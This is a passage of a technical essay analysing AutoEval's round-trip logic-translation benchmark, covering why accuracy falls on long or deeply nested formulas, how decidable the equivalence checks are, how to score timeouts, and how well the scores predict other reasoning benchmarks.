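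Most of the gain over the single model with hints came from accepting more correct statements, so a pass did not necessarily become more reliable. For statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the two-step method accepted 11.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 4.1% for the single model with hints. The benefit also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge compared, a version of the method in which the judge also saw the formal statement scored within a point of the single model with hints.

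### A formula as its own reference

AutoEval can be defended against much of this. It uses the starting formula it generates as the reference, and it measures translation skill rather than certifying an English text. The low rejection rate in Clark and Katz's experiment is not an objection to that use, because an altered formula is just another formula to translate. Clark and Katz also state that they adapted the rival methods rather than reproducing them exactly, and the models they used were small.

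A few undeserved passes among thousands of formulas do little harm when the goal is to measure how well a model translates. Studies of human languages suggest the same. *INVAR-Agri* found that round-trip scores based on meaning correlated well with human ratings of whole translation systems, but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between models' scores on its round-trip benchmark and on a separate test of robustness, and concludes that the classical weaknesses of back-translation do not affect frontier models much. This result is also about the ranking of models and gives no error rate for individual translations that pass.

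However, the reply doesn't cover the English in the middle. A high AutoEval score is good evidence that a model can read the descriptions it writes. If engineers are to rely on those descriptions, someone other than the model has to check whether they mean what the formulas mean. Checking a random sample of the passes would be enough for an estimate. If a careful reader checked 300 of them and found no wrong description, the true rate of undeserved passes would very probably be below 1%. For simple sentences, a grammar-based program like FOL-Proof could do some of the checking and leave the cases it abstains on to a person.

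## Why accuracy falls as expressions grow

AutoEval's scores for long expressions were low, even though undeserved passes can only raise a round-trip score. Karia and colleagues tested 17 models, mostly from 2024. Outside the 3-CNF dataset, none exceeded 50% accuracy on logical formulas with more than 20 operators (connectives). The table gives average scores for five of the models.

| Model | First-order logic, up to 6 operators | First-order logic, up to 30 operators | Propositional logic, up to 30 operators |
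|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 32% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 67% | 19% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 17% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 15% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 9% | 17% |

They also tested Claude 3.0 Sonnet on three of the datasets. It did better than any other model on propositional logic, but was right only about half the time on expressions with more than 20 operators. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped with simple expressions but made almost no difference to complex ones.

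Reasoning models had the same problem. To save money, the team tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on only about 400 formulas, ten for each operator count. According to the slides by Karia and colleagues, both models were at most 50% accurate on formulas with 25 or more operators. With ten formulas, the score at any single operator count could easily be off by 30 percentage points. The result for 25 or more operators is more reliable because it combines about 160 formulas.

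All these scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are poor evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. The reasons accuracy falls as expressions grow may still apply, though.

### What goes wrong in a translation

Karia and colleagues published examples of failed round trips, including these five:

| Starting formula | The model's English | Formula that came back |
|---|---|---|
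| ¬p10∧(¬p9∨p7) | "It is not the case that proposition p10 is true and either…" | ¬(p10∧(¬p9∨p7)) |
| ¬p3∧¬p7 | p3 is not true, and neither is p7 | ¬p3∨¬p7 |
| ¬¬p2∨p3 | p2 or p3 is true, and in addition p2 is not false | (p2∨p3)∧¬¬p2 |
| ¬p2∧p5∧¬p6 | The first proposition is false, the second true and the third false | ¬p∧q∧¬r |
| pred2(p3, p5) | There is a relationship between p3 and p5 such that pred2 holds | ∃p3 ∃p5 pred2(p3, p5) |

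The model's sentence in the top row is ambiguous because "it is not the case that" can apply to p10 alone or to everything that follows. The formula shows the grouping with brackets, but an English sentence has to show it with words. The model's sentence doesn't, and its returned formula follows the wrong reading. In one countermodel, p10 and p9 are true and p7 is false, which makes the original formula false and the returned one true.

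In the second row, the model described the formula correctly and then wrote "or" for "and". In the third row, the description added a claim that isn't in the formula. In the fourth row, the model preserved the structure, but its description left out the names of the propositions, so the model had to invent new ones in the second translation. Karia and colleagues report that GPT-4o often made this mistake. In the last example, which has no connectives, the model turned a claim that two particular objects stand in a relation into the claim that some pair of objects does.

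Some failures come from formulas that people would rarely write. For example, the generator produced ∃x1 ¬pred2(p4), which means that p4 lacks the property pred2. The quantifier has no effect because x1 doesn't appear after it. One model returned ∃x1 ¬pred2(x1), which means that something lacks the property. That is an error, but it may not matter much for translating contracts or specifications.

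Models also misplaced brackets so badly that the software could not parse the result, and this happened more often as formulas grew. But bad brackets alone are unlikely to explain the decline. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a program that translates English into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to propositional logic. The program forces its output to follow the grammar and repairs faulty formulas. As a result, 93.7% of its formulas were well formed, including more than 87% of the very complex ones. But only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the correct one.

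### How small errors add up

A longer formula gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each operator survives the round trip with probability s, independently of the others, and that a formula passes only if all its operators survive. A formula with n operators then passes with probability sⁿ.

| Chance that one operator survives | 10 operators | 20 operators | 40 operators | 100 operators |
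|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.966 | 71% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

So a model can fail half of all formulas with 20 operators while getting almost 97% of individual operators right. If a later model cuts the error rate from one operator in 29 to one in 1,000, its pass rate on formulas with 100 operators rises from 3% to 90%. A low score on long formulas can therefore come from a modest fault that better training might fix.

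This simple model also helps us recognize a sudden collapse. If errors accumulate steadily, every 20 extra operators multiply the pass rate by the same factor, so the rate at 40 operators is the square of the rate at 20. In a collapse, accuracy would stay high up to some size and then fall much faster than steady accumulation would cause.

The averages in the first table allow a rough check. GPT-4o averaged 79% on first-order formulas with up to six operators, which implies that s is about 0.92, assuming that formulas with no operators always pass. With the same s, its average on formulas with up to 30 operators should be 37%, and it was 32%. For the other four models, in table order, the same calculation gives 23%, 16%, 13% and 8%. Their measured averages were 19%, 17%, 15% and 9%.

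A constant error rate therefore predicts every model's average accuracy to within about five points, without assuming that accuracy collapses on longer formulas. Accuracy could still have collapsed, because different curves can have the same average. GPT-4o would also have averaged about 33% if it had passed 79% of formulas with up to 12 operators and none of the longer ones.

### Nesting matters more than length

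Accuracy depends on more than the number of operators, since GPT-4o's value of s differs between datasets. Its scores imply an s of about 0.92 for first-order logic and 0.97 for propositional logic. On 3-CNF formulas it was nearly perfect up to 59 operators, which implies an s above 0.999 if "nearly perfect" means at least 95%. Its error rate per operator was therefore about 30 times lower on 3-CNF than on propositional formulas of any shape, although both use the same three connectives.

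The difference is probably due to nesting. Adding clauses to a 3-CNF formula makes it longer but not deeper, so a model can describe one clause at a time without keeping track of earlier ones. In a formula such as ¬(p1∧¬(p2∨(p3∧¬p4))), each bracket opens before the last one has closed. The English has to make clear where each part ends, and the model failed to do this in the example with p10.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Karia and colleagues tuned their prompts on 3-CNF, which may favour those formulas. Second, although GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.0 Sonnet were nearly perfect on 3-CNF, the other models got worse as the formulas grew, so length alone must have some effect.

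In the other AutoEval datasets, formulas with more operators are also more deeply nested, so the data can't separate the two effects. Accuracy fell in much the same way as either increased. The kind of operator also mattered. Propositional formulas made up almost entirely of "and" and "or" were easier to describe, while accuracy kept falling as the number of negations rose.

A study of temporal logic tried to separate structure from length statistically. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports how often models translated English instructions correctly, using four measures of difficulty:

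- the size of the smallest equivalent formula in the benchmark
- how deeply the operators about time are nested
- the size of an automaton that accepts the same behaviour as the formula
- the length of the English text

Success fell as each of these four measures rose. When the analysis included all four at once, the three measures of structure were still associated with lower success fairly consistently across models, and the length of the English less consistently. This result fits the comparison with 3-CNF. It is also useful because it comes from a different task, in which the model starts from English it didn't write.

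Depth also makes a task harder to learn. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that the training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the number of reasoning steps, and grew faster for more expressive logics. A power law means that each added step requires more training, but it doesn't imply a depth beyond which training stops working.

### Is there a threshold?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Huazhong University of Science and Technology argue in *Logical Phase Transitions* that accuracy holds steady and then collapses once a problem passes a critical level of complexity. They compare this to water freezing.

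Their problems consist of premises and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. They measure complexity by adding up points for everything in the problem:

| Element | Points |
|---|---|
| "And" or "or" | 1 |
| Negation | 2 |
| Quantifier | 2 |
| Each step of reasoning needed | 2 |
| "If" or "if and only if" | 3 |
| Exclusive "or" | 3.5 |

The complexity score is the square root of the total. Suppose the premises are that it is raining, that if it is raining then the road is wet or the sensor is broken, and that the sensor is not broken. The question is whether the road is wet. The premises contain one "if" (3 points), one "or" (1) and one negation (2), and the answer takes two steps (4). The total is 10, so the complexity score is √10, or about 3.2.

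The weights come partly from a search for values that correlated well with accuracy, but they add little to simpler measures. The weighted total has a correlation of −0.39 with accuracy, compared with −0.37 for the number of reasoning steps alone.

Plotting accuracy against the square root of the number of points can suggest a threshold, something like a phase transition, even when nothing special happens at any level of complexity. Suppose that errors accumulate steadily with the number of points, and that a model which has made an error guesses among the three answers. Plotted against the number of points, accuracy falls fastest at the start and then levels off at one third. If we use the square root instead, the same curve starts out almost flat, gets steeper and then levels off.

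The table compares such a curve with the measured accuracy of two of the 16 models. The curve assumes that the nine bins are equally wide and that the model solves half the problems in the fifth bin without guessing.

| Complexity bin | Steady accumulation | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 93% | 86% | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 87% | 82% |
| 4 | 76% | 78% | 84% |
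| 5 | 67% | 72% | 79% |
| 6 | 58% | 60% | 70% |
| 7 | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 8 | 45% | 47% | 32% |
| 9 | 40% | 47% | 34% |

DeepSeek V3.1 follows the steady curve closely. Qwen3 14B is much better evidence for a threshold, since its accuracy fell about 25 points between the sixth and seventh bins and was soon no better than guessing. But only four of the 16 models dropped more than 20 points from one bin to the next. One of those, Qwen3 4B, fell to 35% in the fourth bin and climbed back to 53% in the sixth, which looks more like noise than a threshold.

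Zhang and colleagues give better evidence that structure affects accuracy independently of length. Among problems with about 14 to 18 premises, accuracy fell from 78% on the simplest to 50% on the most complex. The number of premises was nearly constant, so it can't explain the drop.

They also argue that the threshold is an intrinsic limit, because neither training nor step-by-step reasoning moved it. With Qwen 2.5 7B, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 61% to 76% on the least complex problems, but only from 39% to 39.4% on the most complex. However, this was a small model that wrote little. The longest response in the sample the team analysed for length had about 415 tokens (words or pieces of words), while reasoning models can write thousands. The team also ran the open models in a compressed form to save computing power, which may have reduced their accuracy.

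### Harder classes of language

Another explanation is that some expressions require a type of memory that language models lack. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the machine needed to recognize them. A regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language needs a stack, where items are added and removed only at the top, which is enough to check that every bracket has a partner. A context-sensitive language needs a tape as long as the input, for example to check that a string consists of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. Recursively enumerable languages need an unlimited tape.

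In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 115 tasks from all these classes. In a typical task, the model gets a description of a machine and must simulate it on a given string, then report the number of steps, the final state and some counts. The model gets credit only if every part of the answer is right. The context-free tasks fall into two groups, depending on whether the machine ever has a choice of moves.

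| Class | Average of the 12 models | o3 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 22% | 33% | 6% |
| Context-free, no choice of moves | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| Context-free, with a choice | 16% | 29% | 22% |
| Context-sensitive | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| Recursively enumerable | 11% | 22% | 10% |

Average scores fall along the hierarchy, with the biggest drop right after the regular languages. Dong and colleagues instead place a cliff between context-free and context-sensitive languages. They also conclude that performance follows the hierarchy strictly, but only one of the 12 models, Qwen3 235B, did worse at every step down the table. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular languages, which should have been the easiest. Each class has only 15 to 29 tasks, so a single task changes a model's score by three to seven points, and many of these differences could be chance.

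Their other results are better explained by accumulating errors than by the lack of a certain kind of memory. Accuracy fell sharply as the input strings got longer. The team used DeepSeek V3.1 to grade the failed answers, and it generally gave high marks for understanding the terms and lower marks for applying the rules. The models seemed to interpret the machine's definition correctly but lose track of its state.

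DeepSeek V3.1 also did better with repeated attempts. It answered 9% of the context-sensitive tasks correctly on average, but at least one of 32 attempts was correct for 44% of them. Repetition helps a model that makes random slips, because it will sometimes get through a long task without one. If DeepSeek V3.1 had lacked the necessary memory, it would have gained much less, except by lucky guesses.

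### When the test causes the drop

Some of the failures in that study may come from a flaw in the test. In the example Dong and colleagues print, a machine checks whether "abba" is a palindrome. When it reads an "a" in state q1, its rules allow it either to move right or to mark the letter and turn back. The grading program chooses between these using information that the question leaves out. The choice affects how many steps the machine takes, so a model could easily report a different number and fail even if it followed the rules correctly.

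Limits on answer length can also create a false collapse in accuracy. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models the truth table of an operator and asked them to evaluate chains such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C). ZENT is an invented name for exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. On five-operator chains, GPT-4o got 98% right when the problem used the usual name, XOR, and 44% when it used ZENT.

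GPT-4o scored only 44% on the ZENT problems because a token limit cut it off before it reached an answer, though this had looked like a failure to reason with unfamiliar words. Rao and colleagues had limited answers to 256 tokens, and GPT-4o needed about 357 on average because it worked through the problems step by step. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose to 100%.

Even with enough room, longer chains were not always harder. For an operator called TARN, which is true only when both inputs are false, GPT-4o scored 100% with one operator, 36% with two and 98% with three. The prompt called for only "True" or "False". With two operators, GPT-4o mostly gave just that one word and got it wrong, while with three it worked through the problem despite the instruction. In a follow-up test, prompting it to show its work raised its score on two-operator TARN chains from 33%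 to 100%.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% on ZENT chains with six operators, 80% with seven and 100% with eight. In the main experiment, it made 31 errors across all the seven-operator chains. Each time, it correctly worked out that the result was "True" but then answered "False". If testing had stopped at seven operators, the drop might have been reported as the start of a collapse in accuracy.

These tasks are easier than a round trip because the model only has to find one truth value. Still, GPT-4o scored at least 98% with every group of operators from six up to ten, so it could follow a chain of nested brackets. Its trouble in AutoEval must have come at least partly from translating the nesting into English and back.

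A length limit also affected AutoEval. When GPT-4o translated regular expressions, it often repeated itself until it reached the limit, so it produced fewer valid expressions than Phi and Llama 3, which are much smaller models. The repetition was a fault in the model, but a different one from misunderstanding the pattern.

The choice of notation also affects accuracy. *NILE* (2026) presents a notation designed to resemble how people describe formal languages in English. A model translated 92% of the descriptions correctly into NILE, but only 80% into regular expressions and grammars. Since the descriptions had the same meaning in both cases, part of the gap must come from how awkward some ideas are to express in the older notations. A grammar, for instance, has no direct way to state how many times something occurs, so the writer has to build the count out of rules that refer to themselves.

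### What newer models can do

Nobody appears to have published a round-trip curve by operator count for the models of late 2026. The closest results leave the question open:

- Amrollahi and colleagues used 2026 models for their round trips with Texas statutes, but they started from English and did not sort the results by the size of the formula.
- Clark and Katz tested round trips in November 2026, but on small models. Of 3,000 translations of their longer sentences, 1,288 were malformed.
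- *ITPEval* (2026) reports round trips that start from 100 mathematical theorems in English and pass through the languages of several proof checkers. About a third of the outputs were acceptable to the checkers Rocq and HOL Light, and about 11% to Lean 4. A checker can accept a statement that has changed its meaning, so these figures don't measure how often the meaning survived.

Current models may well do far better on AutoEval than those of 2024. In the table of survival rates, a small rise from 0.966 to 0.999 turns failure on most 40-operator formulas into success on nearly all of them. An inexpensive test on a few hundred generated formulas could settle whether models have improved this much.

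Models have produced very long formal texts that are correct. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A model would need an error rate below one line in 24 million to have an even chance of writing 17 million correct lines in one pass. With Lean checking the work, it can make far more mistakes, because the checker rejects a faulty step and the model can try again, so errors don't accumulate with length. AutoEval measures a single pass without a checker, in which one misplaced bracket is enough to fail.

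A checker can also help with translation, as it did when models repaired their translations of the Texas rules. But that checker could only compare two formulas the model had written, whereas Lean can verify every step of a proof.

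## When the equivalence checker itself reaches its limits

A failed round trip counts against a model only if the checker has shown that the two formulas differ. If the checker runs out of time first, the tester has learned nothing about the translation. How often this happens depends on the formal language, because expressions are far harder to compare in some languages than in others.

### What a comparison costs

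Satisfiability in propositional logic is NP-complete, a standard result that *Constraint Logic Programming over Infinite Domains with an Application to Proof* (2017) cites in describing a tool that searches for counterexamples. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check quickly. For satisfiability, that evidence is a row of the truth table that makes the formula true. "Complete" means that no problem in NP is harder. Equivalence is in coNP because every "no" has short evidence, a countermodel on which the two formulas differ in truth value. It is coNP-complete, and no easier than satisfiability, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to p∧¬p.

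These results describe how the worst case grows with the size of the problem. AutoEval's propositional formulas use only twelve letters, so a truth table of 4,096 rows can show whether any two are equivalent, however many operators they have. If a model adds three new letters, the table still has only 32,768 rows. The checker's limits therefore can't explain why scores on propositional logic fell as formulas grew.

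Checking whether two regular expressions are equivalent is harder in principle. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in the early 1970s that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly a huge amount of time. One difficulty is that converting a short pattern into an automaton can produce a very large one. In a notation with a sign for "or", a one-line pattern can match exactly the strings of 0s and 1s whose twentieth character from the end is a 1. The smallest deterministic automaton for that pattern has 2²⁰ states, over a million, because it must track the last twenty characters.

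AutoEval's grammar has no "or" operator, and its patterns are small in practice. Karia and colleagues report that for fewer than 10% of the patterns, the smallest automaton has more than seven states or links.

The main difficulty is first-order logic, where equivalence is undecidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid. A procedure that decided equivalence would also decide validity, because a formula is valid exactly when it is equivalent to a trivial truth such as ∀x (P(x) ∨ ¬P(x)).

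### Why a first-order checker can search forever

Undecidability limits a checker more when two formulas are not equivalent than when they are. Every valid first-order formula has a finite proof, so a complete prover, one that eventually tries every possible proof, will confirm any true equivalence if it runs for long enough. Elad and Shoham (2026) point out in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* that there is no such guarantee for countermodels, in which the two formulas differ. A second program can search for countermodels of increasing size and will find any finite one, but some pairs of formulas differ only in infinite models, which this search never reaches.

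| The two formulas | Search for a proof | Search for a finite countermodel |
|---|---|---|
| Are equivalent | Stops | Never finds one |
| Differ in some finite world | Never finds one | Stops |
| Differ only in infinite worlds | Never finds one | Never finds one |

Here is an example of the last kind. Let T(x, y) mean that y is taller than x.

- **A:** Nobody is taller than themselves, and if y is taller than x and z is taller than y, then z is taller than x.
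- **B:** The same, and there is somebody whom nobody is taller than.

In a finite world, B is true whenever A is. If you start with anyone and keep moving to somebody taller, you can never come back to the same person, because that person would then be taller than themselves. So you must eventually reach somebody whom nobody is taller than. A and B differ only in a world with no end of taller and taller people, such as the whole numbers with "greater than" in place of "taller than". If a model turned A into B, the checker could search forever for a proof or a finite countermodel.

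*Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Padon and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in software verification. Solvers typically answer "unknown" or time out in such cases, although the infinite counterexample usually doesn't correspond to a real fault in the program. Similarly, if A and B describe the staff of an office, an infinite counterexample to their equivalence usually doesn't correspond to a real difference between them.

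Counting only finite worlds would reverse the problem. The search for countermodels would then find every difference, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no proof system can confirm everything that holds in all finite worlds.

Elad and Shoham instead describe some infinite worlds in a finite way. For A and B, the people can be the integers, with T(x, y) meaning x < y. The claim that everybody has somebody taller then means that every integer has a larger one. Programs can always decide such claims about the order and addition of integers, so the checker can confirm that this world is a countermodel. The method can't work for every pair of formulas, because first-order equivalence is undecidable.

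AutoEval's grammar could generate both A and B, but it probably produces few pairs like them. Its generator puts a name in each place in a predicate and replaces it with a variable only a quarter of the time, while A needs the same predicate several times with only variables. Some timeouts may be searches that would have ended a minute later, but we can't tell which from the timeout alone.

### Formulas that a program can always compare

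*∀uto∃val* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of AutoEval, suggests either setting a time limit or generating only formulas from decidable parts of first-order logic. The second option needs care, because logicians usually call a class of formulas decidable when a program can always tell whether a *single* formula in it is satisfiable. Checking whether two formulas in the class are equivalent can still be undecidable.

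| Class of formulas | Satisfiability | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Only "for every" (∀\*), no function symbols | Decidable | Decidable |
| "There is", then "for every" (∃\*∀\*), no function symbols | Decidable | Undecidable |
| One-place predicates only | Decidable | Decidable |
| All of first-order logic | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The asterisk means any number of quantifiers of that kind. The ∃\*∀\* class is popular in software verification because its satisfiable sentences have small models. According to Feldman and colleagues, each satisfiable sentence is true in some world with no more things than the sentence has names and existential quantifiers combined, so a program only has to check worlds up to that size.

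To compare φ and ψ, however, a checker must determine whether φ∧¬ψ or ψ∧¬φ is satisfiable. Negation swaps "there is" and "for every", so if ψ has the form ∃\*∀\*, ¬ψ has the form ∀\*∃\*. In 1920 Thoralf Skolem showed how to turn any first-order sentence into a ∀\*∃\* sentence that is satisfiable exactly when the original is. Deciding satisfiability for ∀\*∃\* sentences is therefore as hard as for all of first-order logic.

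This makes equivalence undecidable even between two ∃\*∀\* sentences. The negation of any ∀\*∃\* sentence χ has the form ∃\*∀\*, and χ is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is equivalent to the trivial truth ∀x (P(x) ∨ ¬P(x)), which is also in the class. A program that could decide whether any two ∃\*∀\* sentences are equivalent could therefore decide satisfiability for every first-order sentence, which is impossible. A and B, for example, are both in the class and both true in a world with one person, but no finite world makes one true and the other false.

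*Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026) treats the ∃\*∀\* class as sentences with names and only universal quantifiers, by replacing each leading "there is" with a new name. This shortcut doesn't work for checking equivalence, because it preserves satisfiability but not meaning. For example, it turns "Somebody is late" into something like "Ana is late", which is not equivalent.

Truly universal sentences don't cause this problem. If φ and ψ are both universal, φ∧¬ψ combines a universal sentence with an existential one, and a program can rewrite it as an ∃\*∀\* sentence. With twelve names and three variables in each formula, only worlds of up to 15 things need checking. In a world of that size, "for every x" is a long "and", so an ordinary propositional solver can check whether φ∧¬ψ can be true.

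The same reasoning covers any mixture of universal and existential sentences in which neither kind of quantifier appears inside the other. "Every human drinks coffee but some are not dependent on it" is such a mixture, but "Every student read a book" is not.

Formulas with only one-place predicates are also safe, whatever the order of their quantifiers, because negating or joining them never produces a two-place predicate. *Separateness of Variables* (2019) reports that every satisfiable sentence of this kind has a model whose size is at most exponential in the sentence's length. AutoEval's eight predicates would allow at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of object, and if the formulas don't use identity, a model needs only one object of each kind.

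### The model can leave the safe class

A tester controls the starting formula but not the one the model returns. Suppose the starting formula is universal and the model returns a formula of the form ∀x∃y. The checker can still decide whether the first formula entails the second, since Feldman and colleagues note that entailment from an ∃\*∀\* premise to a ∀\*∃\* conclusion is decidable. If the entailment fails, the translation was wrong. If it holds, the checker has to try the reverse direction, where it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer.

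The tester could mark every response outside the decidable class as wrong, but this would reject some correct translations written in an unusual way. It is safer to restrict the vocabulary to predicates that take one argument, because any response that follows the vocabulary then stays within the decidable class. Mistral's model often added equals signs, which AutoEval's formulas don't use, but logic with only one-argument predicates remains decidable even with them.

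But one-place predicates can't express who read which book or who is taller than whom. A grammar limited to them would leave out the sentences in which the order of "every" and "some" matters most, and these are good tests of translation.

Larger decidable classes don't avoid the problem if they contain all ∃\*∀\* sentences. Sturm, Voigt and Weidenbach (2015), in *Deciding First-Order Satisfiability when Universal and Existential Variables are Separated*, present one such class, and *Paxos Made EPR* (2017) uses another, which divides things into sorts such as students and books. The latter allows "for every student there is a book" as long as these dependencies never form a circle. Comparing the two readings of "Every student read a book" does create a circle:

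1. One reading requires a book for every student.
2. The negation of the other requires, for every book, a student who did not read it.

A solver can still find the small countermodel with Ana and Ben, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed in general. The same is true for unrestricted first-order formulas. For a benchmark meant to test translation broadly, I think a rich grammar with a time limit is the better choice, provided the tester reports timeouts properly.

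### How to count a timeout

Karia and colleagues set a time limit and report that 0.66% of their results reached it. If the timeouts were spread evenly over everything they tested, that share would be too small to notice. It could matter if the timeouts cluster among the largest first-order formulas, where the checker has the most to search.

The dataset sizes show how large the effect could be. First-order formulas make up about 43% of the expressions, so if all the timeouts came from them, about 1.5% of first-order results timed out. If all of those involved formulas with 33 to 37 operators, about 12% of the results in that range would have timed out. This assumption is deliberately extreme, but scores on long first-order formulas were low enough for 12 points to matter. The group released the results of its formal checks with ∀uto∃val, so anyone should be able to count the timeouts at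 each size.

The table shows how much the scoring rule could matter in such a case. In this hypothetical example, the checker proves 100 of 500 formulas equivalent, refutes 342 and times out on 58.

| Policy | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Count timeouts as failures | 20.0% |
| Drop timeouts | 22.6% |
| Abstain and report the range | 20.0% to 31.6% |

Counting timeouts as failures gives a lower limit on the model's accuracy, but it penalizes the model for the checker's limitations. Dropping them is fair only if the unresolved translations are right about as often as the others, which depends on the checker. If the checker searches only for proofs, wrong translations are the most likely to time out. If it also searches for small countermodels, it will catch most wrong translations quickly, and the timeouts may include many correct translations that need long proofs.

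Abstaining is the most honest policy because it keeps "not proved" separate from "disproved". The counterexample tool in *Constraint Logic Programming over Infinite Domains with an Application to Proof* needed a similar distinction. Its developers had limited it to finite domains, so they could conclude nothing when it found no counterexample. They later had it track whether its search was exhaustive, because an exhaustive search that finds no counterexample is a proof. FOL-Proof's abstentions likewise separate inconclusive results from conclusive ones.

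A range is harder to put on a leaderboard than a single number, but a tester can often narrow it by rerunning the unresolved cases with a longer time limit or a different prover. Answers that the software can't parse are different from these unresolved cases. Karia and colleagues marked such answers as wrong in their FOLIO comparison, which is reasonable because producing a readable answer was part of the model's task.

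A checker can also return a wrong verdict because of a bug. Karia and colleagues assume that their provers and parsers are sound, and reduce the risk by choosing widely used software. Running two independent provers on a sample would test that assumption.

### Long formulas that mean very little

Even a checker that always returns a result can produce a misleading score if the formulas are degenerate. All contradictions are equivalent, because each is false in every situation. If a formula with forty operators is a contradiction, a model can pass by returning p∧¬p or any other contradiction.

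With only twelve letters, some long formulas are very likely to be contradictions. Suppose a program joins ten letters with "and", choosing each at random and negating it half the time. About 84% of the resulting formulas are contradictions because they contain some letter both with and without a negation. If a model leaves out one of the ten letters when translating one of these contradictions, the result is still a contradiction about nine times out of ten. The checker then correctly passes the careless translation, since all contradictions are equivalent.

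This may help explain why models did better on propositional formulas made almost entirely of "and" or "or". Such formulas are easier to describe, but mistakes in them may also be less likely to affect the result. Long chains of "or" have the same weakness because they tend to be true in every situation.

A 3-CNF formula with k clauses, by contrast, has 2k signs for "or" and k − 1 for "and", for a total of 3k − 1. Twenty clauses give 59, the dataset's maximum, and twenty sizes with 500 formulas each give its total of about 10,000. These published sizes suggest that the operator count leaves out negations, though Karia and colleagues do not state this.

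If it is right, the longest formulas have 20 clauses over 12 letters, a ratio of 1.67, which is far below the threshold of about 4.26, so nearly all of them are satisfiable. A formula of this size is true on about 283 of the 4,096 truth-table rows on average, and leaving out a clause would add about 40 more. The checker would detect most omissions, so the near-perfect scores on this dataset are stronger evidence of careful translation. They don't show that a model can solve hard satisfiability problems, because the dataset contains almost none.

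Simply making the formulas longer would spoil the test. With 100 clauses, or 299 operators, fewer than one formula in 150 over twelve letters would be satisfiable, so almost any translation that kept most of the clauses would pass. A tester who wants formulas with hundreds of operators, as real specifications often have, needs to add letters too.

In first-order logic, some of the apparent complexity comes from double negations and idle quantifiers, which bind no variable. For example, ∀x1 ¬¬pred3(p5) means only that p5 has the property pred3. Idle quantifiers are common when most places in a formula contain names. If each of four places has a 25% chance of becoming a variable, about 32% of formulas have no variables, and any quantifiers in front of them are idle.

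Regular expressions have the same gap between form and meaning, since a deep tree can correspond to a tiny automaton. For example, ((0\*)\*)\* matches exactly the same strings as 0\*. Karia and colleagues nevertheless found that tree depth affected accuracy much more than automaton size did. Depth is a reasonable measure of how hard a pattern is to describe, because the model has to describe it as written, but it is a poor measure of how much meaning the description could lose.

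A tester can use the same checker to find the worst cases by testing whether each starting formula or its negation is unsatisfiable. If either is, the formula carries no information about the situation, and the tester can remove it or score it separately. Deleting double negations and quantifiers that bind no variable before counting operators would resolve many of the other cases.

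## Do scores on formal expressions predict reasoning elsewhere?

People usually want to know whether a model will reason well about their own problems, which rarely involve translating random formulas. An AutoEval score is therefore most useful if it predicts performance on other tasks. Karia and colleagues argue that it does, and they propose a way to measure its predictive power.

### Predictive power

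The *predictive power* of benchmark A for benchmark B is the probability that, of two models, the one that does at least as well on A also does at least as well on B:

Pr(L₁ ≥ L₂ on B, given that L₁ ≥ L₂ on A)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the two models. If the rankings had nothing to do with each other, the predictive power would be about 50%. If they were identical, it would be 100%. Here are three models on AutoEval's first-order formulas with up to 30 operators and on LogiEval's first-order questions:

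| Model | AutoEval | LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 68% |

GPT-4o ranks above the other two models on both benchmarks, but GPT-4o-mini ranks above Llama on AutoEval and below it on LogiEval. The benchmarks agree on two of the three pairs of models, so the predictive power is 67%.

The published tables list 16 models, which make 120 pairs. In 107 of those pairs (89%), the model with the higher AutoEval score also does better on FOLIO's English reasoning questions. Eight of the 13 exceptions involve GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did much worse on FOLIO than expected from its AutoEval score. For first-order LogiEval, the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, leaving out those with tied AutoEval scores.

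Predictive power doesn't account for the size of the gap between two models' scores. When no models tie, it is also the same in both directions, so FOLIO predicts AutoEval exactly as well as AutoEval predicts FOLIO. We can't tell from a high value whether skill at translation helps a model reason.

### The correlations

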